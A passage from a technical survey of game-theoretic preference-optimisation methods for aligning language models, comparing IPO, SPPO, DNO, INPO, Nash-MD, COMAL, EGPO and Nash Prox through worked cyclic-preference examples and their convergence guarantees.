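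(f(y⁺) − f(y⁻) − 1/(2τ))².

The loss uses the same target for every pair, but it can still recover win rates because the better response sometimes loses. If y beats y' with probability P, the target for f(y) − f(y') is +1/(2τ) in a share P of the comparisons and −1/(2τ) in the rest, so it averages (P − 1/2)/τ. When these averages form a cycle, the network cannot match them all, because it assigns only one number f(y) to each response. The least-squares fit sets each f(y), up to a constant, to the average of the targets for y against the responses in the data. That average is (s_μ(y) − 1/2)/τ, where s_μ(y) is the win rate of y against those responses.

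The three-response game shows this with an equal mix as μ and τ = 1.

| Comparison | Average target | Fitted difference | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | +0.400 | +0.033 | 0.367 |
| C over B | +0.400 | +0.033 | 0.367 |
| A over C | +0.300 | −0.067 | 0.367 |

The fitted differences equal the differences between the scores of 46.7%, 50% and 53.3%. The remainder is the same for every step around the cycle, and no set of scores for single responses could reduce it. Freezing the opponent removes this cyclic information.

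The result holds only if the two responses in each pair come independently from the same policy. If one comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, the fit no longer gives each response's win rate against a single opponent. The verdicts must also vary the way people's verdicts do. If a developer replaces them with majority labels, all three responses get the same score, just as they do when a reward model is fitted to such labels. A judge that outputs a probability avoids this problem because the developer can use (P − 1/2)/τ as the target, which also reduces noise.

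If one response wins every comparison in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two probabilities grows, whereas the squared IPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap, which limits how far the policy moves. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the winner's odds over the loser by 148 relative to the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a fixed dataset can also reach a low loss on the data while giving high probability to poor responses outside it.

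### Moving the opponent

Offline IPO never updates its opponent. Calandriello and colleagues made one change: both responses now come from the current policy, with fresh comparisons at every step. The gradient treats those samples as given and does not account for how changing the policy would change them. This online IPO can stop only at a policy with

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s_π(y)/τ).

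The policy π appears on both sides, so it is the best reply to itself once the KL penalty is included. It is therefore the equilibrium of the regularised game, in which both players are subject to a KL penalty, even though IPO did not originate in game theory. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average gradients of online IPO and self-play point in the same direction.

The link is even closer when a policy gradient uses both responses in each pair. Let z be 1 if y beats y' and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the IPO loss gives a positive multiple of

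−(z − 1/2 − τ · (f(y) − f(y'))) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')).

This is the self-play update, with the verdict counted positively for y and negatively for y'. The overall sign differs only because a loss is minimized. Tiapkin and colleagues note that the two methods therefore give the same update on each sample, apart from a constant factor and the limit they place on very large updates. Neither method requires a numerical win rate.

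A method that uses online comparisons is not necessarily equivalent to self-play. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with only two responses, online DPO never stops at the equilibrium of the regularised game unless the preference is exactly 50–50. If one response wins 90% of the time, online IPO stops when that response's log-probability relative to the other's has risen by 0.4/τ, since 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Online DPO stops at 2.2/τ because it matches the log-odds of winning instead of the win rate.

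Later methods extend both forms of IPO. IPO-MD, from Calandriello and colleagues, samples from a blend of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does. Nash Prox, from Tiapkin and colleagues, adds a second penalty that keeps the model close to a slowly updated copy of itself, to steady training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adds constraints to the objective and has offline and online versions.

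### Estimating the win rate

Generating new responses at every gradient step takes a lot of compute. Several methods from 2024 instead work in rounds, sampling a large batch of responses from π_t and training on it before sampling again. Each round is meant to carry out the exponential-weights update.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit that update one response at a time. (Their method, SPPO, is separate from the SPO of Swamy and colleagues, who worked independently.) For each prompt, they sample K responses from π_t, have a pairwise model compare them with one another, and average the results to get an estimated win rate ŝ(y). The loss is

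(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (ŝ(y) − 1/2))².

SPPO therefore needs numerical win rates, and comparing all K responses takes on the order of K² judgments per prompt. SPPO also approximates log Z_t as η/2, so a response that wins exactly half the time keeps its probability.

The approximation is very close in the worked example, where log Z_t is 1.503 and η/2 is 1.5. log Z_t is never below η/2, and the difference grows with the step size and the spread of the scores. Suppose three equally likely responses have scores of 30%, 50% and 70%, and η is 10. Then log Z_t is 6.04 instead of 5, and the targets imply probabilities that add up to 284%. No policy can meet all of these targets, so the network can only fit them approximately. Wu and colleagues derive the constant by assuming that one response in each pair is certain to win, and that either is equally likely to be the winner. They note that other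 assumptions about preferences would give other constants.

The reason to accept this approximation is that it sets a target for each response separately. Let a be the change in the winner's log-probability, divided by η, and let b be the same for the loser. With one pair and a definite verdict, the two losses are

- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

The IPO loss is zero at a = −1 and b = −2, where both responses have become less likely and their lost probability has gone to responses that nobody judged. The SPPO loss there is 4.5, and it is zero only if the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Pal and colleagues that DPO can lower the loser's probability while barely changing the winner's, and argue that this problem is worst when there is only one pair per prompt.

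Wu and colleagues prove that the average of SPPO's policies approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes exact win rates, the true Z_t, and a network that can represent each new policy exactly, so it doesn't cover the η/2 version they used in their experiments. They also show that the squared loss is closely related to a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward, except that the samples are drawn at the start of the round. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the margin ŝ(y) − 1/2 in the target according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

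### Regressing on score differences

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, avoids estimating Z_t by comparing two responses. Let D be the change in log(π/π_t) for y₁ minus the change for y₂. In the exact update, D equals η · (s_t(y₁) − s_t(y₂)), since Z_t is the same for both and cancels. DNO turns each side into a probability with the logistic function and minimises the cross-entropy between

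- the target, σ(s_t(y₁) − s_t(y₂)), and
- the prediction, σ(D/η).

The cross-entropy is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the exact update. REBEL, another method from 2024, fits the same differences with a squared error. Because this is a regression, the training responses do not have to come from π_t and can include answers from a stronger model. The fit's accuracy still depends on whether the data cover the responses that the old and new policies are likely to give.

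This version needs accurate win rates for both responses. Rosset and colleagues considered this requirement unrealistic, so their experiments used a simpler procedure. In each round, they sampled several responses per prompt from π_t, added an answer from GPT-4, and had GPT-4 rate them all. They kept only pairs with a large gap in ratings and trained on them with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference policy. At the end, they chose the policy that performed best on held-out data instead of averaging the policies as the theorem requires.

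Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented this procedure and list where it departs from the theory. The DPO loss uses a target of 1, as if the better response were certain to win. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1, and the target can be at most σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply the scores and the coefficient 1/η by the same constant, which leaves the intended update unchanged. A larger coefficient makes the regression less accurate for a given amount of data, so they also discard pairs with small gaps. Tsai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 and did not test other values. They add that a large gap on a rating scale from 0 to 6 is not the same as a large gap in win rate.

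A more basic difference is that the annotator gives each response one rating, so the ratings for a prompt always form a ranking and the selected pairs can never contain a cycle. Ratings can still act somewhat like win rates, because the annotator sees all the candidates together and may rate each relative to the rest. Even so, the procedure is close to repeated DPO with carefully chosen pairs, as Tsai and colleagues say. They did not test how it handles cyclic preferences.

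### Rounds without win rates

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) combines training in rounds with IPO's way of avoiding win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, aim at the regularised game, so their update also pulls the policy toward the reference:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to exp(η · s_t(y)) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · π_t(y)^(1 − ητ).

Staying near the previous policy π_t keeps the updates stable, and staying near the reference policy π_ref limits how much the policy can exploit the judge's errors. With η = 3 and τ = 0.05, for example, the exponents are 0.15 on π_ref and 0.85 on π_t.

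Define g(y) as log π(y) − ητ · log π_ref(y) − (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y). For the exact update, g(y) − g(y') equals η · (s_t(y) − s_t(y')), because the normalising constant cancels. Zhang and colleagues then prove that minimising

(g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) − η/2)²

over judged pairs has the same solution as regressing on the true score differences. The reason is the same as for IPO: the win and loss targets average out to the scores if both responses come independently from π_t. INPO therefore needs only a binary verdict for each pair. With unlimited data, its only approximation is the network's ability to fit the new policy, whereas SPPO also depends on its estimate of Z_t. With limited data, the noise that SPPO would average out before training goes into the training targets.

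Two special cases connect INPO to the other methods. If τ is zero, the reference policy drops out and the loss becomes the IPO loss with π_t as the reference, whose target is the plain exponential-weights update. If ητ equals 1, the update is no longer anchored to the previous policy, and the target becomes the full best reply to π_t in the regularised game. Zhang and colleagues warn that this greedy choice is unstable, as in the three-response game, where full best replies go around the cycle.

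| Method | Source of the responses | Normalising constant | Numerical win rate needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy gradient | Current policy, at every step | Does not arise | No |
| IPO | Fixed dataset | Cancels | No |
| Online IPO | Current policy, at every step | Cancels | No |
| SPPO | K per prompt from the current policy, each round | Replaced by η/2 | Yes |
| DNO, in theory | Any policy with good coverage | Cancels | Yes |
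| DNO, in practice | Current policy and a stronger model, each round | Cancels | No, ratings |
| INPO | Pairs from the current policy, each round | Cancels | No |

All these methods except the practical form of DNO use the average win rate as the score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* instead uses average log-odds, which gives more weight to lopsided comparisons.

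## Which algorithms reach the equilibrium, and which circle around it?

The exponential-weights update raises a response's probability according to its win rate against the current policy. When preferences form a cycle, repeated updates move the policy in widening circles around the Nash policy. Some methods prevent this by adding a penalty that pulls the policy inward, and others by scoring responses against an estimate of the next policy. These methods don't all reach the same equilibrium, and most of their guarantees assume conditions that language-model training doesn't meet.

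### Why self-play spirals outward

Let π* be the Nash policy, and measure how far the current policy is from it by KL(π* ‖ π_t). One exact step of size η changes this distance by

log E[exp(η(s_t(y) − ½))] − η(P(π* ≻ π_t) − ½),

where s_t(y) is the win rate of response y against π_t, and the average E runs over responses drawn from π_t.

In the three-response game, where B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% and A beats C 80%, every policy ties with the Nash policy, so the second term is zero. The first term is positive unless the policy is already at the equilibrium. The scores s_t(y) average one half, and because the exponential curves upward, the average of the exponentials exceeds the exponential of the average. Every step therefore takes the policy further away, whatever the step size. Starting from an equal mix with η = 3, the policies are:

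| Step | A | B | C | Worst win rate | KL from the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 0.009 |
| 5 | 37.0% | 16.4% | 46.6% | 42.6% | 0.042 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 43.9% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 0.174 |
| 15 | 5.2% | 15.3% | 79.5% | 32.3% | 0.582 |
| 20 | 71.6% | 0.5% | 27.9% | 32.5% | 0.929 |

The first circuit takes about ten steps. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Near the equilibrium with η = 0.3, a circuit takes about 100 steps, and the KL distance grows by roughly half with each circuit.

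Plain self-play converges on prompts where one response beats all the others. For these prompts, π* always gives that response and wins more than half the time against any other policy, so the second term outweighs the first once the steps are small enough. Spiralling is therefore a concern only for prompts without such a response, which may be a small share of the total.

### Convergence on average

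Although the policy spirals outward, the average of all the policies it passes through approaches the equilibrium. Each step changes the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities by η times the difference in their scores. Starting from an equal mix, after T steps this gives

log(π_T(y) / π_T(y')) = ηT · (s̄(y) − s̄(y')),

where s̄ is the win rate against the average of the first T policies. If the log-ratios grow more slowly than T, the differences in s̄ must shrink towards zero. All the responses then score equally against the average policy, as they do against the Nash policy in this game. In the example, the average of the first 20 policies gives A, B and C with probabilities 30.3%, 25.8% and 43.8%. Its worst win rate is 47.2%, compared with 32.5% for the policy at step 20.

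The self-play theorems behind SPO and SPPO establish only average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. They do not establish last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

To use the average of 100 language models, a developer must keep all 100 and pick one at random for each answer. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 1.6 terabytes. Averaging the models' weights produces a single network, but its responses generally don't follow the average of the original distributions. Munos and colleagues tried a version of this called Nash-EMA, which uses a moving average of past weights as the opponent. They describe it as a first-order approximation to the mixture of past models.

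Fictitious play, a method from 1951, also relies on averages. In each round, the new policy is the best reply to the average of all earlier policies, so training itself requires comparisons against all of them.

### A test on the three-response game

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues ran several training methods on this game, starting from probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% for A, B and C. They gave each method enough sampled comparisons to keep sampling error small.

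Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. In each round, DPO fits such a policy, the next batch of comparisons shows that another response beats the one it favours, and the policy switches. Iterative IPO, whose exact solution is the exponential-weights update, circled away from the equilibrium. SPPO did too, which suggests that its approximate normalising constant made little difference here.

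INPO converged to a different point from the game's Nash policy because it penalises moving away from the starting policy. With the penalty Liu and colleagues used, τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is 27.5% A, 28.0% B and 44.5% C, and its worst win rate is 47.1%. Only their own method, COMAL, converged to the Nash policy of 4/11 A, 3/11 B and 4/11 C. COMAL's remaining gap fell by roughly ten orders of magnitude over 5,000 iterations.

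### The regularised game

INPO solves what Munos and colleagues call the regularised preference game, in which both players pay for moving away from the reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, because the KL penalty gives each policy only one best reply. In a zero-sum game, a strategy from one equilibrium is also a best reply to a strategy from any other, so two different equilibria would give some policy two best replies.

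The equilibrium is the point where online IPO stops, at which the policy is its own best reply:

π_τ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/τ),

where s(y) is the win rate of y against π_τ itself. Economists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium.

The guarantee of winning at least half the time now applies to P_τ and includes both penalties. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

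P(π_τ ≻ π') ≥ ½ − τ · [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)].

The ordinary win rate against a rival can therefore fall below one half by up to τ times the rival's KL divergence from the reference, so a rival close to the reference can gain almost nothing. But with τ = 0.1, a KL divergence of 5 lowers the guaranteed win rate to roughly zero. A rival that always gives the same response has a divergence at least that large if the reference produces that response less than 0.7% of the time, and almost any specific paragraph is much rarer than that.

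The actual loss is often smaller than this bound allows. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium of the three-response game gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.337, 0.283 and 0.379. Its strongest opponent, which always answers C, has a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.1, so the bound guarantees a win rate of only 39%. The true worst win rate is 48.8%. The equation for π_τ explains the gap, because it implies that a response y beats π_τ with probability

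½ + τ · [log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)].

The loss therefore depends on how much training has already raised the probability of y. If y beats the policy by a wide margin at the equilibrium, training must have raised its probability a lot. C's probability rises from 33% to 38%, and the formula gives a win rate of 51.2%.

Exploitability depends on the reference policy as well as the penalty. With the same τ, using the starting policy as the reference, as Liu and colleagues did, raises exploitability from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

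Some developers want the penalty because it keeps the policy close to the reference. Munos and colleagues point out that the preference model may be accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and that the reference may be a policy known to be safe. In either case, the regularised equilibrium can be a better target than the exact Nash policy of an unreliable preference model.

### Nash-MD

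Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to reach the regularised equilibrium with its last iterate. Each step has two parts:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference in a geometric mixture: π̃_t(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Take an exponential-weights step from the blend, using win rates against the blend: π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

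For example, suppose the reference is uniform, τ is 0.1, η is 3 and the current policy is the 20–50–30 mix.

| Response | Current policy | Blend | Win rate against the blend | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 23.7% | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| B | 50.0% | 44.9% | 46.9% | 39.8% |
| C | 30.0% | 31.4% | 60.9% | 42.4% |

The blend pulls every probability towards one third, and the update then shifts probability towards C, which does well because B is still common. The step reduces the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium from 0.104 to 0.077.

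Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term is the inward pull of the reference, and the second allows for overshooting. With a fixed step size, the bound cannot fall below 2η/τ. Shrinking the steps as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)) removes this floor and gives

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on how rare they are under the reference, which is an advantage over some related methods. It is still loose: in the example step, 2η² is 18, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the improvement that occurred. With τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 steps to reach 0.01, and halving τ quadruples that number.

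The method doesn't need to store earlier policies, but it needs samples from the blend, and mixing two language models token by token only approximates those samples. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason INPO samples from the current policy instead.

### Ordinary mirror descent with a penalty

INPO performs online mirror descent on the regularised game. Its update starts from the same blend as Nash-MD, but uses win rates against the current policy, π_t. A fixed penalty is enough to stop the spiral if the steps are small. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, each step multiplies the KL distance by an average of about

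(1 − ητ)² + 0.044η².

The first term comes from the pull towards the reference and the second from the rotation around the cycle. With τ = 0.1, the factor is below 1 and the policy converges when η is less than about 3.7. With τ = 0.01, the limit drops to about 0.45. A weak penalty therefore requires small steps and longer training. A full best reply corresponds to ητ = 1, which removes the first term but makes the second 4.4 when τ is 0.1, so the policy moves away from the equilibrium.

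*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* generalizes this idea by proving that full best replies converge geometrically if its measure of the preference matrix's size is less than 1. In the three-response game, best replies converge near the equilibrium when τ exceeds about 0.21.

Zhang and colleagues prove that INPO's last iterate has a KL distance from the equilibrium of at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of 1 and Bτ. They assume that, throughout training, every response's log-probability stays within B of its value under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption and show that, with a fixed step size η of at most τ/(τ² + ½), each step multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 − ητ/2. Researchers call this a linear rate because the error falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step size, the distance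 shrinks by at least about 1% per step, so cutting it by a factor of 100 takes at most about 470 steps.

Language-model training uses much larger steps than these. Liu and colleagues set ητ to 1/3 and used η as high as 500, which implies a τ of about 0.0007. At that τ, their theorem permits a step of only about 0.0013. A network trained for one pass over a small dataset never makes the full change that such a large η specifies, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether these runs converge.

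### COMAL and a moving reference

COMAL uses the regularised game to reach the Nash policy of the original game. It solves the regularised game with the current reference, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The penalty keeps each round stable, and updating the reference removes the penalty's bias over successive rounds. In the three-response game with τ = 0.1 and exact solutions, the bias disappears quickly.

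| Round | A | B | C | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| 1 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 37.9% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 26.6% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 49.8% |
| Nash policy | 36.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 50.0% |

The proof that COMAL moves inward starts from the equation for a regularised equilibrium. With π_t as the reference and π_{t+1} as the solution,

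log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = (s_{t+1}(y) − ½)/τ − c,

where c is the same for every response. Averaging both sides over π_{t+1} shows that −c equals KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), because a policy ties with itself. Averaging over π* then gives

KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + (P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − ½)/τ.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so for any τ the distance from the Nash policy never increases. The only difference from plain self-play is that the scores are win rates against the new policy π_{t+1} instead of the old one, which makes the policy drift inward rather than outward.

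To prove that COMAL converges, Liu and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. They call this assumption mild and note that it is weaker than the bounded log-ratios other proofs require, but it is unlikely to hold for a language model. If a prompt has a single best response, the Nash policy gives all the others zero probability. Even if there is no single best response, the equilibrium may give positive probability to very few responses. In the web-search experiments of Dudík and colleagues, the equilibrium mixed at most five rankers.

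If one response strictly beats all the others, the policy converges to it. By the equation above, the terms (P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − ½)/τ sum to at most the initial distance, so they must shrink to zero, and that can happen only if the policy approaches that response. If the equilibrium instead mixes some responses and excludes others, the equation still shows that the distance never grows, but the published proof of convergence doesn't apply.

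Solving each round exactly would take infinitely many inner steps, but Liu and colleagues prove that approximate solutions are enough if the error in round t is at most c₁²/(9t⁴), where c₁ depends on the starting policy and the equilibrium. For the three-response game with a uniform start, this allows an error of only about 10⁻¹⁹ in the first round, which would take thousands of inner steps to reach by their own convergence rate. They ran 25 per round, and COMAL still converged. The method therefore appears to need much less accuracy than the theorem requires, at least in small games. The theorem also gives no convergence rate for the outer rounds.

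*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a closely related, independently developed algorithm. According to Liu and colleagues, its last-iterate theorems require solving each regularised game exactly.

Once the reference moves, nothing ties the final policy to the original model, so over many rounds COMAL's policy can drift towards exploiting any errors in the judge. Some reward-based training also moves its reference. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained with a method that replaced the reference every 400 steps, and that using win rates as the reward would turn this method into a form of COMAL.

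### Extragradient methods

COMAL drifts inward toward the equilibrium because it scores responses against the next policy, but finding that policy takes an inner loop. Extragradient methods avoid the loop by using a trial step to approximate the next policy. They measure win rates against the trial policy, then return to the starting policy and take the real step using those win rates.

In the three-response game with η = 3 and no penalty, the trial step from an equal mix is the exponential-weights step from the previous section. The real step also starts from the equal mix but uses the win rates against the trial policy, which are 47.7% for A, 47.3% for B and 54.3% for C. The resulting policy is 31.2% A, 30.8% B and 38.0% C. The KL distance from the Nash policy falls from 0.0086 to 0.0065, whereas an ordinary step would have raised it to 0.0119.

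Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply this idea to the regularised game. Both of their steps start from the blend of the current policy and the reference:

- trial: π_{t+½}(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
- real: π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+½}))

After T iterations, the KL distance from the regularised equilibrium is provably at most (1 − ητ)^T times its initial value. If the measured win rates contain random noise with variance σ², the rate stays the same, but the policy settles within a distance of the equilibrium proportional to σ²/τ. This distance grows as the penalty τ weakens.

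EGPO can also approximate the Nash policy of the original game without moving the reference. For n possible responses and a uniform reference, Zhou and colleagues set τ to ε/(4 log n). The duality gap, which in the original game is twice the exploitability, is then below ε after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε. According to Liu and colleagues, mirror descent takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to solve the regularised game once with a small τ.

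The step size is a serious limitation, since the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1). At the largest allowed η, with τ = 0.1 and three responses, the distance shrinks by 1.4% per step. With the same τ and 1,000 responses, the distance takes about 20,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7), and a language model has far more possible responses than that.

Zhou and colleagues also wanted an update that a neural network can carry out in a single gradient step. Many other methods define the next policy as the exact minimum of a loss, which developers approximate with a few gradient steps, so errors can accumulate. EGPO's step equals one gradient step on a version of the IPO loss that compares each of two responses with a third, drawn from the current or the trial policy. This holds only if the first two are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. Almost all text sampled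 that way would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at a high temperature, limited to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

In simulations with exact updates and a separate parameter for each response, EGPO's error fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. EGPO outperformed the other methods most at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty plotted. Nash-MD with a fixed step size levelled off at a higher error. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well as EGPO, so EGPO's extra step seems to matter most when the rotation is strong relative to the pull toward the reference.

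### Optimistic methods

Optimistic methods also look ahead, but they extrapolate from the last two policies instead of taking a trial step. One form of the update replaces the score s_t(y) with

2s_t(y) − s_{t−1}(y).

For example, if a response's win rate has just fallen from 55% to 52%, the update uses 49%. Each step then needs win rates against only one new policy. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game with η = 1, an ordinary step increases the KL distance by about 4.4% on average, while optimistic steps eventually reduce it by about 4.6% each.

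In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that optimistic multiplicative weights reaches the Nash policy of the original game without a KL penalty. The last iterate converges linearly after a burn-in period in which the policy may oscillate. As with COMAL, the proof assumes that there is an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability.

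A 2020 theorem also required the equilibrium to be unique, and its rate contained the factor exp(−3 log(n)/p), where n is the number of responses and p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues replace this factor with p³. In the three-response game, p is 3/11, so the factor improves from about 0.000006 to 0.02. But p can't be larger than 1/n, so with 1,000 responses p³ is at most one in a billion. The bound on the burn-in period contains n²/p⁶, which is at least n⁸.

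Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in zero-sum games generally. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the game, even though its average converges at a rate of 1/T. A guarantee of linear convergence is therefore of little use for estimating training time unless the constants are known.

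Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use the same idea to train language models. They prove that the duality gap is proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for earlier methods, and that the last iterate converges at a linear rate. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, extend linear last-iterate convergence to harmonic games, which can have many players. These include two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every option, such as the three-response game. The result covers several kinds of update besides multiplicative weights, and an extragradient version.

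### Nash Prox and neural networks

All the theorems so far treat a policy as a table in which each response's probability can change separately. In a neural network, raising the probability of one response also changes the others, and the objective is no longer concave in the parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse this case.

Tiapkin and colleagues begin with the self-play policy gradient, which gives the same updates as online IPO. Its last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium if τm ≥ G², where G limits how much a change in the parameters can change the policy, and m measures how steep the objective remains while the policy is still suboptimal. The condition sets a minimum penalty τ for each network, below which the opponent may change faster than the learner can adapt. They don't know whether the condition is necessary, but in their simulations with a small τ, the policy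 didn't improve steadily.

Their solution adds a second KL penalty, of strength τ₂, towards the policy from the previous round. Each round solves a regularised game with a total penalty strength of τ + τ₂, which can be strong enough to meet the condition even when τ is small. The two penalties act like a single penalty towards a blend of the reference and the previous policy. If τ₂ is ten times τ, the blend gives a weight of 1/11 to the reference and 10/11 to the previous policy.

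The second penalty is zero at the equilibrium, where the previous and new policies are the same, so the policy still converges to the regularised equilibrium for the original reference. COMAL has only the penalty towards its moving reference, so it converges to the Nash policy of the original game.

If each round's inner problem is solved accurately, the KL distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ/(2τ₂) per round. For τ₂ = 10τ, this factor is 1.05, so halving the distance takes about 14 rounds. A larger τ₂ makes each round easier to solve but requires more rounds.

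For a single prompt and a policy stored as a table of probabilities, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. For many prompts and a well-behaved network, the general bound is on the order of 1/ε⁴, so reducing the error tenfold could take 10,000 times as many comparisons. Stronger assumptions about the reference policy lower the bound to 1/ε². The proofs also require batches that grow during training, because noise in the gradient makes the opponent drift.

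Nash Prox is the practical version. Instead of solving each round and then copying the policy, it maintains a target network whose weights are a moving average of the weights in training:

θ_target ← (1 − κ) · θ_target + κ · θ.

About 1/κ gradient steps correspond to one round. Tiapkin and colleagues gradually reduce κ, so the target changes more slowly as training goes on. Their convergence theorem covers the version with separate rounds, which the moving average approximates.

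In one synthetic experiment, a neural network had to choose among a fixed set of actions after seeing a random matrix, and preferences could be cyclic. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox had the lowest error. Online DPO diverged, and the error of the other baselines rose and fell during training. EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise the network, although EGPO had performed strongly in simulations by Zhou and colleagues. Those simulations used exact tables, so the two findings are compatible, and they suggest that a linear convergence rate for a table may not carry over to a network.

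For language models, the time each step takes can matter more than the number of steps. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. The available EGPO code was slow because it repeatedly moved the optimiser's state out of memory and back, so a better implementation might need fewer GPU-hours.

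### The guarantees side by side

The table lists the main guarantees. T is the number of steps and n is the number of possible responses. Memory means the models each method needs besides the judge and the model being trained. All the guarantees except Nash Prox's assume that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately.

| Method | Game solved | Policy that converges | Rate | Extra models in memory | Main assumptions |
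|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play (SPO, SPPO) | Original | Average | Gap falls as 1/√T | All past policies, to use the average | Exact win rates |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | Reference | Exact win rates, shrinking steps |
| INPO | Regularised | Last | KL falls as 1/T, or linearly with small fixed steps | Reference, previous policy | Bounded log-ratios for the 1/T rate |
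| COMAL | Original | Last | No rate for the outer rounds | Moving reference, previous policy | Equilibrium uses every response |
| EGPO | Regularised, or original to within ε | Last | Linear, or about 1/ε steps | Reference, trial policy | Steps smaller than about 1/(2n) |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | Linear after a burn-in | Previous policy | Equilibrium uses every response |
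| Nash Prox | Regularised | Last | Linear in outer rounds, up to the inner error | Reference, moving-average target | Well-behaved network, growing batches, separate rounds |

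## How many comparisons does a large set of responses need?

Most of the convergence theorems treat win rates as known. In practice, every comparison requires a call to a judge. The total number of calls depends on n, the number of responses a language model could give to a prompt, and K, the much smaller number it generates for that prompt in one training step, such as 8 or 16.

### The space of possible responses

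A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2500 responses of 500 tokens. The full preference table for one prompt would have about 10^5000 entries, which is too many to write down, so linear programming cannot solve the full game.

The exponential-weights update doesn't need the table, and the number of rounds in its guarantee grows only with the logarithm of n. The previous section's formula for how one step changes the KL distance from the Nash policy holds for any fixed policy q. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma turns it into a bound: a step of size η changes KL(q ‖ π_t) by at most η²/8 − η(P(q ≻ π_t) − ½). A KL divergence is never negative, so adding up T steps gives

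P(q ≻ p̄) − ½ ≤ KL(q ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8,

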